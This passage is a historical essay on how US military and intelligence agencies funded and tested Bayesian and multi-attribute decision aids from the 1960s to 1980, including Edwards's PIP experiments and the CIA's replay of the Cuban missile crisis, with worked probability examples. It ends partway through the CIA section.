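# Why formal decision aids for military judgment were adopted slowly or abandoned

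## What formal decision aids are and who paid for them

A formal decision aid is a procedure or computer program that helps a person make a judgment or choice by structuring it and doing part of the calculation. The person supplies small numerical judgments, such as how likely an event is or how much one consideration matters compared with another, and a fixed rule combines them. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US armed forces and intelligence agencies paid psychologists, statisticians and engineers to build these aids for some of their hardest questions, including whether an enemy was about to attack, what a foreign government would do next, and which equipment to buy. Aids for choosing equipment and measuring the combat readiness of units came into routine use, but most of those meant for warning, intelligence and command never got past trials.

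Nearly all of these aids drew on decision analysis, which lays out options, uncertain events and values, puts numbers on them, and compares the options by expected value. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) classes it as a prescriptive discipline, in which analysts help real people, who are not perfectly consistent, by using a theory of how a perfectly consistent person would choose. The mathematics is simple, and one invented warning problem can show most of it.

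### Probability as strength of belief

Most statisticians of the 1950s defined a probability as a long-run frequency, like the share of heads in many coin tosses. That definition is of little use to a commander whose radar has just picked up a rising object, an example the psychologist Ward Edwards (1966) used in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, his final report on an Air Force contract. The object is either a missile or a satellite on its way to orbit, and because the event happens only once, its frequency can only be zero or one. The commander can still think one of the two more likely. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen or is true. In Edwards's practical test, it is the most a person would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if the event occurs. Someone who would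 pay at most 30 cents holds a probability of 0.3.

Many statisticians thought such probabilities had no place in science. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field's beginnings, Raiffa (2002) recalled that colleagues at Columbia University were so hostile to them that he kept his own change of mind quiet. He and his students later collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists at firms including DuPont and Ford. The numbers were fairly easy to get but poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the events occurred. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only a third of the time. Raiffa answered the doubters by quoting the statistician Leonard Savage: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

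### Revising a probability: a warning example

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 on an attack mean one chance of attack for every nine chances of none, a probability of 0.1. Each new report has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if an attack is coming than if none is. Revision is then a single multiplication:

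new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a warning staff begins the day with odds of 1 to 9 that an attack is coming and receives three independent reports, with likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 0.5. The first two reports raise the odds. The third lowers them, because it is half as probable if an attack is coming as it is if no attack is coming. Multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn gives 3 to 9, then 12 to 9, and finally 6 to 9. The probability of an attack is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 6/15, or 0.4. The order of the reports does not affect the result.

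If a radar has a long record of false alarms, someone might calculate the likelihood ratios from it. When there is no record of past cases, an expert has to judge the probabilities. Edwards's example was the probability that the Soviet Union would have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour.

### From a probability to a choice

A probability of 0.4 does not yet settle what to do. For that, decision analysts turn to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Where the outcomes are costs, the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let an alert cost 10 units whether or not an attack follows. Let an attack cost 100 units if it finds the forces unprepared and 40 if it finds them on alert, on top of the price of the alert itself. With *p* for the probability of attack:

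expected cost without an alert = 100*p*

expected cost with an alert = 10 + 40*p*

Calling an alert and doing nothing have the same average loss when 60*p* = 10, that is, when *p* is one in six. Above that probability, the alert has the lower average loss. At the opening probability of 0.1, the average loss is 10 for doing nothing and 14 for an alert, so the staff waits. After the three reports, the average losses are 40 and 26, so the staff should call the alert, although an attack is still less likely than not.

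The same calculation shows how much further information is worth. If the staff could learn for certain whether an attack was coming, it would call alerts only before real attacks. The expected cost would drop from 26 to 20 (0.4 times 50), so even a perfect report would be worth no more than 6 units. Kelly and Peterson (1975), in *Decision Theory Research*, describe a real calculation of this type, made to decide how much to spend on watching Cyprus in case Americans there had to leave during fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The analysts found that a perfect report would be worth at most $360,000.

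The factor of 4 applies only if the second report is independent of the first. If both came from the same intercepted message, the second adds no information, and the staff should leave the factor out. The odds are then 1.5 to 9, a probability of one in seven, which is too low to justify the alert, so counting the message twice would reverse the decision.

Edwards noted that reports may be connected without overlapping in this sense. If the Soviet army cancelled all leave and Moscow recalled its diplomats, both events might well follow from a plan for war, and analysts could safely multiply the two likelihood ratios. Multiplying them gives the wrong answer when the reports are connected through something other than the hypothesis. His example was a murder case in which the suspect is left-handed and the blow came from the left. Together, these facts are much stronger evidence than separate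 judgments of each would suggest. Edwards expected that analysts could often ignore such connections, particularly in data from technical sensors. This was optimistic for written intelligence, where several accounts may go back to one informant.

*Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978), a long review of the field, sets out other conditions. Observers must report each item reliably, and the situation must stay the same while the reports come in, which it may not if the enemy is still deciding what to do. Someone must also draw up a complete list of hypotheses beforehand, for example that the enemy will attack one objective, attack another, or stay where he is. Fischer and his co-authors conceded that analysts often simply declare such a list complete, and that drawing up a usable one may be a major obstacle in practice.

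### Scoring options on several attributes

Many military choices depend less on what will happen than on what matters most. Multi-attribute scoring (multi-attribute utility analysis in the technical literature) means rating each option on several attributes, weighting the attributes by importance and adding up the weighted ratings. Fischer and colleagues illustrate it with the choice of sites for anti-ballistic missiles. Officials first agree on a broad aim, national security, and divide it into deterrence and defence should deterrence fail. They keep dividing until they reach quantities that experts can estimate: the shares of retaliatory forces, population, industry and agriculture that would survive an attack. The weights and ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

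| Attribute | Weight | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory forces | 0.4 | 80 | 50 |
| Population | 0.3 | 40 | 70 |
| Industry | 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| Agriculture | 0.1 | 60 | 40 |
| Weighted total | | 60 | 57 |

Site A wins narrowly. If the officials move a tenth of the weight from retaliatory forces to population, the totals become 56 and 59, and Site B wins. Analysts call this a sensitivity test. It is often the most useful part of the exercise because it shows a divided committee whether its disagreement affects the choice.

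Simple addition works only if the value of a gain on one attribute does not depend on the level of the others. This condition sometimes fails, as the analyst Ralph Keeney found when hospital managers weighed shortages of blood against blood that spoiled on the shelf. But in its plainest form the method requires no probabilities, so a procurement office can score four radios without anyone having to quantify an adversary's intentions.

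### Judging the parts and combining them by rule

Both techniques are based on the premise that people judge the parts of a problem better than they combine them. Fischer and colleagues summed up the approach as "divide and conquer". Edwards had already divided the work between people and machines in 1966, when he split a decision into 13 tasks. He gave seven to people alone, including recognising that a decision was needed, listing the options, judging values and estimating likelihood ratios. He gave three calculations to machines alone: merging the value judgments, merging the evidence, and picking the option with the highest expected value. People and machines shared the other three tasks.

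Miller, Kaplan and Edwards ran the clearest military test of the premise in the late 1960s, using a simulation in which Air Force pilots and officer cadets worked on allocating fighter strikes. Requests for missions arrived one after another, and aircraft were scarce. One group judged how valuable each target was and decided how many aircraft to send. A second group only judged the values, and a program allocated the aircraft. The experimenters compared both with a model that knew every request in advance. Unaided allocation reached 40 to 50 percent of that model's score, while human values with machine allocation reached 85 to 90 percent. Since people supplied the values in both groups, the gap is good evidence that the unaided group's errors came from combining those values.

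It is less certain how far this carries over to other tasks. Allocating scarce aircraft against unknown future requests is a dynamic programming problem, and Fischer and colleagues thought it "scarcely surprising" that people cannot do dynamic programming in their heads. In laboratory search problems, people seldom chose the best place to look, but their costs were rarely more than a quarter above the minimum. The case for helping people judge evidence about threats rested largely on conservatism, the laboratory finding that people revise their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem says they should. This finding led Edwards to design probabilistic information processing (PIP). *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes a method in which people estimate likelihood ratios and a computer combines them. The premise also doesn't cover the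 start of a decision. Fischer and colleagues admitted that psychologists still did not know how people recognise a problem or think up options, and every later calculation depends on both.

### Where the methods came from

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) supplied the theoretical basis, deriving subjective probabilities and values together from a person's choices among gambles. In the same year Edwards published the survey that made decision making a subject for psychologists. At the Harvard Business School, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned the theory into a working method for managers, and Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named it "decision analysis" in 1966. The military connection goes back at least to the late 1940s, when Raiffa, then a graduate student, worked on submarine detection for a project of the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science-funding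 arm. Multi-attribute scoring also owes something to defence research. Raiffa traced his part in it to the summer of 1964, which he spent at the RAND Corporation criticising reports that he thought gave too little attention to competing objectives.

### Sponsors and contractors

The Air Force was the first large funder. Its Decision Sciences Laboratory at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts, which had a staff of 37, paid for Edwards's work at the University of Michigan under two contracts. Edwards reported on the earlier one in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965). The Air Force's Aerospace Medical Research Laboratories at Wright-Patterson in Ohio also supported a parallel group at Ohio State University. In *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability*, Schum, Goldstein and Southard of that group studied how people estimate probabilities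 in a simulated system for diagnosing threats.

On 20 June 1966, two months after the experimental work at Michigan ended, the Air Force announced that it would abolish the Hanscom laboratory. In its last progress report, the Decision Sciences Laboratory (1966) attributed the decision to manpower cuts across the command and the "comparatively low priority" of its programme within the division that housed it. The closure took effect on 1 April 1967. Edwards wrote in his final report that the research had been shorter than planned and that some studies were unfinished, but he did not connect this with the laboratory's closure. He expected other Air Force money to support the continuation of part of the work, and some later came from Wright-Patterson.

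In the 1970s the main sponsor became the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research. It was renamed DARPA in 1972, but its contractors went on writing ARPA for years. The agency's Advanced Decision Technology Program aimed to develop methods of decision making and transfer them to users in the Defense Department. The Office of Naval Research monitored the work for ARPA and also ran its own project on decision aids for naval task force commanders. The Army's behavioural laboratory, the Army Research Institute, played a larger part in the 1980s, when it paid for research on how experienced commanders decide.

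ARPA money went to Stanford, Harvard, the University of Southern California (to which Edwards had moved), the Stanford Research Institute, the Oregon Research Institute and a company called Perceptronics. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review that ARPA sponsored, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1976) counted over a thousand books, articles and reports in five years on how people decide and how to help them decide better.

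Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in McLean, Virginia, is the most important contractor in the later cases. Lawrence Phillips, who knew the firm well and helped write its handbook, says in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that it employed more than two dozen decision analysts with doctorates in the 1970s. Kelly and Peterson report that between October 1972 and June 1975 its staff worked with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's own intelligence service), the Navy and the staff of the National Security Council. The subjects included a possible Soviet attack on China, the sale of computers to the Soviet bloc and the Panama Canal treaty. The intelligence agencies were mainly customers and hosts that supplied problems, analysts and classified data, though CIA officers also ran their own trials.

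Decisions and Designs taught as well as consulted. In the same period its people gave or attended more than thirty briefings, seminars and conferences, and they wrote a manual for managers that the Defense Intelligence School and the Air Force Academy used in their courses. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977), a later version of the manual, was available to the public. So one firm developed the aids, trained the users and wrote much of what survives about the results. The 1978 review has a similar conflict of interest. Edwards had invented one of the main methods under review and Clinton Kelly worked for Decisions and Designs, so their admissions of failure deserve more trust than their reports of satisfied users.

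| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1962 | Edwards proposes PIP |
| 1963–1966 | The Air Force pays for the main PIP experiments at Michigan |
| 1967 | The Air Force closes the Decision Sciences Laboratory; the CIA begins its trials of Bayesian analysis |
| 1968 | Raiffa publishes his textbook of decision analysis |
| 1972 | Decisions and Designs begins work for ARPA |
| 1976 | The Defense Intelligence Agency experiments with percentages; staff officers at a military headquarters start using ARPA's computer aids |
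| 1978 | Fischer and colleagues review the results so far |
| About 1980 | The CIA's trials and ARPA's work at the headquarters come to an end |

### What counts as adoption

Documents of the period describe success loosely. Fischer and colleagues report that a warning model is in "trial use" at a command headquarters, that Bayesian techniques are in "production use" in parts of an intelligence agency, and that the Marine Corps has "adopted" a scoring model for combat readiness. These terms could describe degrees of the same thing or quite different things, so comparing the cases requires fixed definitions.

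A trial is a limited period in which people try an aid on real or realistic problems while its developers or sponsors remain involved. A study that consultants carry out for a client also counts as a trial, even if it impressed the client, because the developers did the work. Routine use means use as part of normal work without the developers present. An aid is adopted when it reaches routine use, so an order to adopt one does not count until people are working with it without the developers' help. An organisation abandons an aid when it stops using it, after either a trial or routine use, and returns to its earlier methods or moves to others.

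Adoption in this sense is different from benefit. Smith and von Winterfeldt name two tests for a prescriptive model, whether decision makers find it helpful and whether it helps them decide better, and note that the second is harder to apply. Fischer and colleagues wrote of the military aids that "no one is in a position to say if, or by how much" they had improved actual decisions. A busy headquarters will not run an experiment in which one staff uses an aid and another does not. Most decisions important enough to deserve an aid happen once and have no agreed right answer, and a sound decision may still turn out badly. The reviewers relied instead on laboratory results, the logic of the theory and whether users accepted the aids. Acceptance is the easiest of these to observe in the field, but it is weak evidence of quality. An aid might improve a staff's judgment and still fall out of use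 when its sponsor lost interest, and another might survive mainly because it made a choice easier to defend to superiors.

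## Edwards's system for combining evidence about threats, 1962 to 1974

Edwards proposed PIP in 1962 as a remedy for conservatism, the tendency to revise probabilities too little in response to new information. Laboratory work gave good support for conservatism in simple games of chance, but much weaker support for the claim that a computer combining people's judgments of single reports would diagnose a threat more accurately than an experienced officer.

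### Bags of poker chips

The standard example of conservatism appears in *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), an online reissue of a 1968 survey. One bag of poker chips is 70 percent red and 30 percent blue, and a second bag has the opposite mix. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips from it, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Typical subjects put the probability that this is the mostly red bag between 0.7 and 0.8.

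The correct answer is 0.97. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable, so each blue chip cancels one red. Four reds are left over. Since the bags started at even odds:

new odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments with games of this type. In one version, the bags held 1,000 chips in a 60 to 40 mix. A surplus of 25 red chips should raise the probability of the mostly red bag above 0.9999, but subjects answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Paying subjects for accuracy and asking for odds instead of probabilities each reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. It was also smaller when each chip was weaker evidence, an early sign that conservatism varies with the evidence people receive.

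Another Michigan experiment, by Phillips, William Hays and Edwards, gave more direct support for using a computer. A display gave students the probability of the evidence under each of four hypotheses, and they only had to combine these numbers to judge how likely each hypothesis was. When Bayes' theorem gave 0.95, they answered between 0.50 and 0.75, and when it gave 0.01, they might answer 0.15. Edwards concluded that a computer should do the combining. Schum and colleagues doubted that the result showed as much as Edwards thought, because the students had received almost no instruction in using the displayed probabilities, and people who ignore unfamiliar numbers will do worse than a formula that uses them.

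### How PIP divides the work

Edwards sketched how PIP would work in an air defence command post. Someone first lists the hypotheses, which must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Clerks or programs then discard irrelevant sensor returns and put the rest into a standard form. Each remaining item goes to a likelihood estimator, an expert on both the source and the hypotheses, who judges the item's likelihood ratio for one hypothesis against another. The estimator must not consider how probable the hypotheses themselves are.

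The computer uses this ratio to update the odds. An experienced officer sees the latest probabilities on a screen and can overrule the system if its output is absurd. With five hypotheses and 100 items, the estimators must supply 400 ratios. Edwards thought the opening probabilities hardly mattered, because incoming data would outweigh them within minutes. That may hold for a radar network, but not for a staff that receives three reports in a day. In the warning example, three reports raise the probability of an attack from 0.1 to 0.4. If the opening probability had been 0.5, the same reports would have raised it to 0.86.

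The Michigan team first planned to ask for the probability of each item under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this on all 777 items they had written for a simulation and found it impossible, because the probability of an item depends mostly on how much detail it contains. A report that the cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than a report of candied flowers, whether or not war is coming. The extra detail lowers the probability by the same factor under every hypothesis, so it does not change the likelihood ratio, and people using PIP are therefore asked to estimate only ratios.

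Edwards was unsure whether the estimators should see the screen. Someone who can see the current odds may adjust a ratio until the screen shows the odds he wants, which means he is again combining the evidence in his head. In a small experiment with 11 students, those who could see the running result moved the odds only about two thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those who could not. Edwards recommended hiding the result but expected this rule to be hard to enforce in a real headquarters. Fischer and colleagues describe a later reanalysis of five studies, which found that this kind of feedback was probably the strongest single influence on how extreme people's judgments were. An operational PIP might therefore have reproduced the conservatism it was designed to correct.

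### The Michigan evaluation

The main test of PIP was a large simulation that Edwards, Phillips, Hays and Barbara Goodman published in 1968. Edwards had already described it in full in his 1966 report to the Air Force. The experimenters wrote a fifty-page fictional history of the world up to 1975, in which an expansionist China had beaten Russia in a border war and Europe had formed a shaky confederation after the end of NATO. The six hypotheses were that Russia and China were about to attack North America, that Russia was about to attack Europe, that Russia was about to attack the United Arab Republic, that China was about to attack Japan, that some other major war was about to start, and that peace would continue.

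Reports came from a missile-warning radar, spies and embassies, and photographic satellites. One typical item was an estimate, based on the output of parachute factories and boot shops, that Soviet paratroop units had grown by a fifth. The writers made sure that no item was conclusive. They assembled 18 scenarios of 60 items each. Before working through them, 34 male students took about ten hours of lessons on the imaginary world and a difficult examination.

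The students operated four rival systems. The PIP group judged likelihood ratios. A second group judged the odds of each war against peace directly and revised them after every item, and a third wrote down probabilities. The fourth named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 units if a given war broke out. All four groups started at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace. The other three groups' final odds correlated at 0.85 or more with PIP's, so the groups mostly agreed about which way the evidence pointed, but PIP's odds moved much further.

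| PIP | Odds judged directly | Probabilities judged directly | Insurance prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 for war | 4.6 to 1 for war | 1.9 to 1 for war |
| Even | 1.7 to 1 for peace | 1.3 to 1 for peace | 1.9 to 1 for peace |
| 99 to 1 for peace | 11.9 to 1 for peace | 7.7 to 1 for peace | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

The top row became the headline result, which Edwards and colleagues give in the published article as 99 to 1 for PIP against 4.5 to 1 for the next best system. But Edwards calculated these figures from regression lines, and the axes of his plots end at 10 to 1 in favour of war, so the comparison at 99 to 1 extends the lines beyond the results. He also described PIP as four or five times as efficient as current practice, but he was comparing it with the insurance group, and intelligence staffs do not work by pricing policies.

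A more serious difficulty is that the simulation had no true answer to check the odds against, because nobody had decided by any objective process which war was coming in a given scenario. Edwards admitted that this made it impossible to tell which group was least biased. He proposed instead that, among systems that agree on the diagnosis, the best is the one that reaches it on the least information, provided it can revise its diagnosis as easily as the others. This criterion rewards extreme odds whether or not the evidence justifies them. A program that counted every report twice would agree with PIP about which way each report pointed but move the odds twice as far on a logarithmic scale, so it would beat PIP.

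Edwards distrusted judging probability estimates by which hypothesis was true, because chance can make the evidence favor the wrong one. If an experimenter happens to draw five blue chips and one red from the mostly red bag, a subject who gives that bag a probability of 0.45 is nearer the truth than one who says 0.05. Yet the second subject has used the evidence better, since the correct probability given the draws is 0.03. This is a good argument for a single case, but bad luck averages out over many cases, and one can then check whether hypotheses given odds of 99 to 1 turn out true about 99 times in 100. The Michigan evaluation could not make this check.

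The experiment also doesn't clearly show that PIP's advantage came from a computer correcting people's arithmetic. Students who judged odds directly left their levers in place after each item and only moved them up or down, so they too were judging one item at a time. The difference was that asking for ratios drew more extreme judgments from the PIP group. In about 5,400 judgments, an average PIP operator gave some 105 ratios above 2 or below one half, against 16 in the group that judged odds.

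### Simulations with a true answer

Other experiments did have true answers, and their results were mixed. Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, asked 18 students which of three targets an enemy was bombing, given the points where the bombs fell. Unaided judgment and PIP both favoured the correct target, but PIP gave it a higher probability and reached its final level sooner. When the bombs scattered more widely, unaided judgment got worse and PIP did not. The same laboratory then tried a more complicated version, and Edwards reported that PIP did slightly worse than unaided judgment. Fischer and colleagues thought the strongest evidence for PIP came from Wheeler's 1972 doctoral thesis. Her subjects decided which of two known statistical distributions had produced a set of data. Their unaided odds were far too cautious, but the odds PIP computed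 from their judgments of single items were nearly right.

Schum and colleagues at Ohio State built a test closer to military work. A computer moved the forces of an imaginary enemy around a territory about a thousand miles square. Each build-up followed one of eight strategies and was described by 25 features, such as the number of tactical air squadrons. An intelligence team inferred these features from simulated reconnaissance flights and passed them, with probabilities attached, to four trained evaluators. For every build-up, each evaluator gave a probability to each strategy. In every session, each evaluator also made 824 estimates of how probable each possible state of each feature was under each strategy. The computer combined these estimates using a version of Bayes' theorem that allows for doubt about what the observers saw.

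The experiment ran for 30 four-hour sessions, each with six build-ups. The computer did better at first, but the evaluators had caught up by about the fifteenth session. Over the whole series, the two methods did not differ significantly in the probability they gave to the true strategy. The computer ranked the true strategy first more often, in 54 percent of cases against 47 percent for the evaluators, although one of the four evaluators did better than the computer did when it used that evaluator's estimates. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, a single evaluator had ended slightly ahead of the Bayesian calculation after 240 trials.

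With practice, the evaluators usually became too confident rather than too conservative, often giving one strategy a probability near 1. Schum and colleagues suggested that this happened because wrong diagnoses carried no penalty. After the twenty-eighth session, two evaluators were still ignoring at least eight of the 25 features, a lapse that a formula avoids. In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the reconnaissance data to test the prediction that people would fall further behind the computer as the evidence got worse. The results only partly supported it.

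These gains are small compared with the odds from Michigan. They do not prove that experienced warning analysts could manage without help, though, because the evaluators learned the true strategy from each session at the start of the next and could count how often each feature had appeared with each strategy. An analyst watching for a Soviet attack had no such record, so he would also have found it much harder to supply the probabilities that the computer needed.

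### Why people revise too little

Psychologists argued for years about the cause of conservatism, and whether PIP corrects it depends on the answer. If people misjudge how strongly a single item bears on a hypothesis, the error remains in PIP's result, because PIP multiplies the numbers they supply. Lichtenstein and Feeney found an error of this kind in 1968. They told subjects exactly how bombs scatter around a target, but the subjects apparently ignored this and compared the distances to the two possible targets. Edwards favoured the view that people judge single items well and go wrong only when combining them, in which case PIP removes the error. Fischer and colleagues support this view by citing the larger shortfall in large samples, although Phillips and Edwards had found that the shortfall stayed constant as the data increased.

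People might also have reached the right opinion but been reluctant to state large odds. DuCharme found in 1967 that subjects were fairly accurate up to 10 to 1 in either direction and too cautious beyond that. Wheeler tested this in her thesis with sequences in which the correct odds never went past 10 to 1. Her subjects were nearly right about single items but too cautious about several together, as much inside that range as outside it. By 1978 Fischer and colleagues had concluded that misjudging items and combining them badly both contribute to excessive caution, and that reluctance to state large odds may too. They added that the cause mattered less to users than the waste. If people become only as certain as a fifth of their data would justify, they waste the other four fifths, and perhaps four fifths of the money spent collecting the data.

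In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky rejected the terms of this debate. They argued that people judge a hypothesis by how closely the evidence resembles it, and do not apply Bayes' theorem at all, even cautiously. A sample of eight red chips and four blue looks as much like a mostly red bag as a sample of 80 red and 40 blue does, because two thirds of the chips are red in both. Under Bayes' theorem, only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips counts, so the larger sample is far stronger evidence. Kahneman and Tversky found that sample size had almost no effect on what people expected samples to look like.

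If they were right, conservatism is not a general habit that a machine can correct by making every opinion stronger. People will be too cautious about some kinds of evidence and too bold about others. Research on unreliable reports, which Fischer and colleagues also review, fits this prediction. In one of their examples, an enemy who plans to attack will mass troops with probability 0.9, and one who does not will mass them with probability 0.1. Friendly intelligence reports massing 60 percent of the time when it is happening and 20 percent of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio of such a report is

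(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.24 ≈ 2.3

People often forget that the report may be false and use a ratio of 9, or they multiply 9 by 0.6 and get 5.4. Both answers are far too high. The reliability of most intelligence reports is doubtful, and Fischer and his co-authors thought overreaction was even more dangerous than conservatism, because a false belief that an attack had begun might start a nuclear war.

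Some psychologists went further and called Bayes' theorem an arbitrary standard with no bearing on how people think. The reviewers replied that anyone who wants to use a scale will check its reading against a known weight, whatever mechanism is inside. This is a fair defence of using the theorem to measure error, but it doesn't show that people who judge by resemblance can supply good likelihood ratios, which PIP needs most.

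### Choosing hypotheses and finding numbers

The laboratory experiments began with a prepared list of hypotheses. Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967), in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, considered what would happen without one. They worked for HRB-Singer, a contractor in Pennsylvania, and the Office of Naval Research paid for the study. They favoured Bayesian methods but thought that the problems of choosing hypotheses, deriving numbers and handling dependent data hindered their use.

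A list of hypotheses is easy to complete if one of them is a catch-all, such as "not a submarine" for a sonar contact. But that hypothesis covers whales, schools of fish and wrecks, and a magnetic detector responds differently to a steel wreck than to fish, so nobody can give one sensible probability for the detector's reading. Splitting the hypothesis into specific ones solves this problem but adds work: 25 items of evidence and 50 hypotheses require 1,250 conditional probabilities, plus 50 initial probabilities. The analyst may still have missed the true explanation. Blunt and his co-authors correctly pointed out that any method of analysis can fail in this way, but an analyst writing a paragraph can leave the list open, which a computer cannot do.

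The numbers were just as hard to obtain. Blunt and colleagues asked whether one analyst's 0.85 meant the same as another's, and how anyone could set an opening probability for an event with no precedent, such as the performance of a weapon still being designed. In one worked example, they used average values from a chart by Sherman Kent of the CIA, 0.70 for "likely" and 0.30 for "unlikely". A report that is likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under another then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. But the chart let "likely" mean anything from 0.55 to 0.84 and "unlikely" anything from 0.16 to 0.45, so the same two words could give a ratio anywhere from 1.2 to more than 5.

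### Reports that depend on one another

Blunt and colleagues used an invented naval exercise to show that a calculation can miss decisive evidence when it treats connected reports as independent. Enemy ships fly a black triangular flag half the time and a white square one the other half. Friendly ships divide their time equally between a black square flag and a white triangular one. A lookout sees a white triangular flag. White is equally common on both sides, and so is a triangle, so each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and PIP would leave the odds unchanged. But only friendly ships fly a flag that is both white and triangular, so the two observations together prove that the ship is friendly.

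Repetition causes the opposite error, as the warning example showed. An estimator must therefore judge each report in the light of those already counted:

likelihood ratio of report 2 = P(report 2 | attack, report 1) / P(report 2 | no attack, report 1)

This ratio is 1 for a report that only repeats an earlier one, which is why the probability of an attack in the example fell from 0.4 to about 0.14 and the alert was no longer justified. In practice, two reports often overlap only in part. The alert in the example is justified as long as the second report, given the first, multiplies the odds of an attack by more than 1.2. An estimator would have to know a good deal about where each report came from to tell whether one that appears to multiply the odds by 4 really multiplies them by 1.5 or 1.1, and sources are often what an intelligence service is least willing to disclose.

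Fischer and colleagues report that in Domas and Peterson's 1972 test of the effect of repetition, PIP beat unaided judgment when the data were independent but lost when they overlapped, because it gave excessive probabilities. PIP still lost when the experimenters asked for ratios that took earlier items into account, which in theory solves the problem. A study of weather forecasting, where data overlap heavily, had a similar result. Conservatism can therefore keep people from becoming too certain when they receive the same news several times, and they lose that protection when a machine removes the conservatism.

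Schum and two colleagues proposed a compromise in which people would sort connected reports into bundles and judge one ratio for each bundle, and the computer would combine the ratios. With six items, this method did no better than unaided judgment, but its advantage grew as the number of items increased. However, the experimenters had told their subjects where to look for connections and had used only connections between pairs. Fischer and his co-authors observed that a report received today might interact with one from two months ago, and that an operator with many reports to process would soon be overloaded. The results of Domas and Peterson suggest that Blunt's team was too optimistic in hoping that assuming independence might be good enough for most purposes.

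### Officers try a staged version

In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (1974), Johnson and Halpin of the Army Research Institute tried to make the estimator's task easier. They argued that tactical reports are much harder to judge than laboratory data, because the judge must understand the process that produced them. An officer may have little idea how probable a given tank movement is if the enemy means to attack, but he can often say what it implies about the position of the enemy's striking force. Their model links the report to the force's posture, the posture to warning indicators, and the indicators to the enemy's possible courses of action. Experts estimate beforehand the probabilities that connect these stages, and the computer uses them to calculate how each report changes the probability of each course of action.

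Each link weakens the evidence, and people allow for this too little. In one experiment, 18 enlisted men had to identify an enemy division from information about a company, a battalion or the division itself. The more stages lay between the information and the division, the more overconfident the men became. A computer can do this part of the calculation correctly, but Johnson and Halpin knew of no formal procedure for choosing the stages. They found building the chain difficult and slow for most tasks in tactical intelligence, although they hoped that a structure built for one scenario would serve in others.

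They tried the system, in a pilot study and an experiment, on more than 20 intelligence officers, who resembled the intended users more closely than students would have. Each participant received 50 messages about an enemy on manoeuvres near a border and had to judge whether he would attack, defend or withdraw. Officers with the aid gave a higher probability to what the enemy did, and identified it earlier, than officers without it. But the experimenters had supplied the probabilities linking the stages, and they warned that this might have biased the comparison. All the participants thought that such a system would use information more efficiently, speed up the work and make operations officers more willing to accept intelligence conclusions, but most did not expect it to make those conclusions more accurate. Johnson and Halpin considered the aid acceptable to analysts but conceded that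 the trial could not guarantee its use in the field.

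## The CIA's trials of Bayesian analysis, 1967 to 1980

When Johnson and Halpin had officers read messages about an invented enemy, the CIA had already spent seven years trying Bayes' theorem on real intelligence, first on old crises and later on wars that might break out within a month. Its analysts knew the Michigan research on PIP and divided the work between people and formula in the same way.

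### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed a Bayesian model to run on recent crises. *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, reports the first completed test, which used the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The test compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would not, despite the sharp rise in its military aid in the summer of 1962.

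The calculation starts in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the missiles. The Soviet Union had never sent such weapons to another country, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of the more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba that agents and refugees had already supplied. Each later item of evidence then received a likelihood ratio. To allow for doubtful sources, Zlotnick added a reliability rating *r*, the probability that the report was accurate:

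new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ʳ

A rating of 1 leaves the ratio unchanged. A rating of 0 changes the ratio to 1, so the report has no effect. This version of the formula covers reports that may be entirely made up. Analysts need a more complicated formula for a source who mistakes one event for another.

Zlotnick printed two of the items. In March 1962, the Cuban party had removed a veteran Communist from its leadership, and in July Raúl Castro left Moscow without the usual ceremony. Such friction was slightly less probable if missiles were on the way, so this item received a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. In the second item, Cuban sources hinted that the danger of an American invasion would be over by September. It received a ratio of 1.5 to 1, but a reliability of only 0.5. Raising each ratio to the power of its reliability gives factors of 0.86 and 1.22, which almost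 cancel out. Turning odds of 10 to 1 against into even odds would take about eleven independent items as strong as the second.

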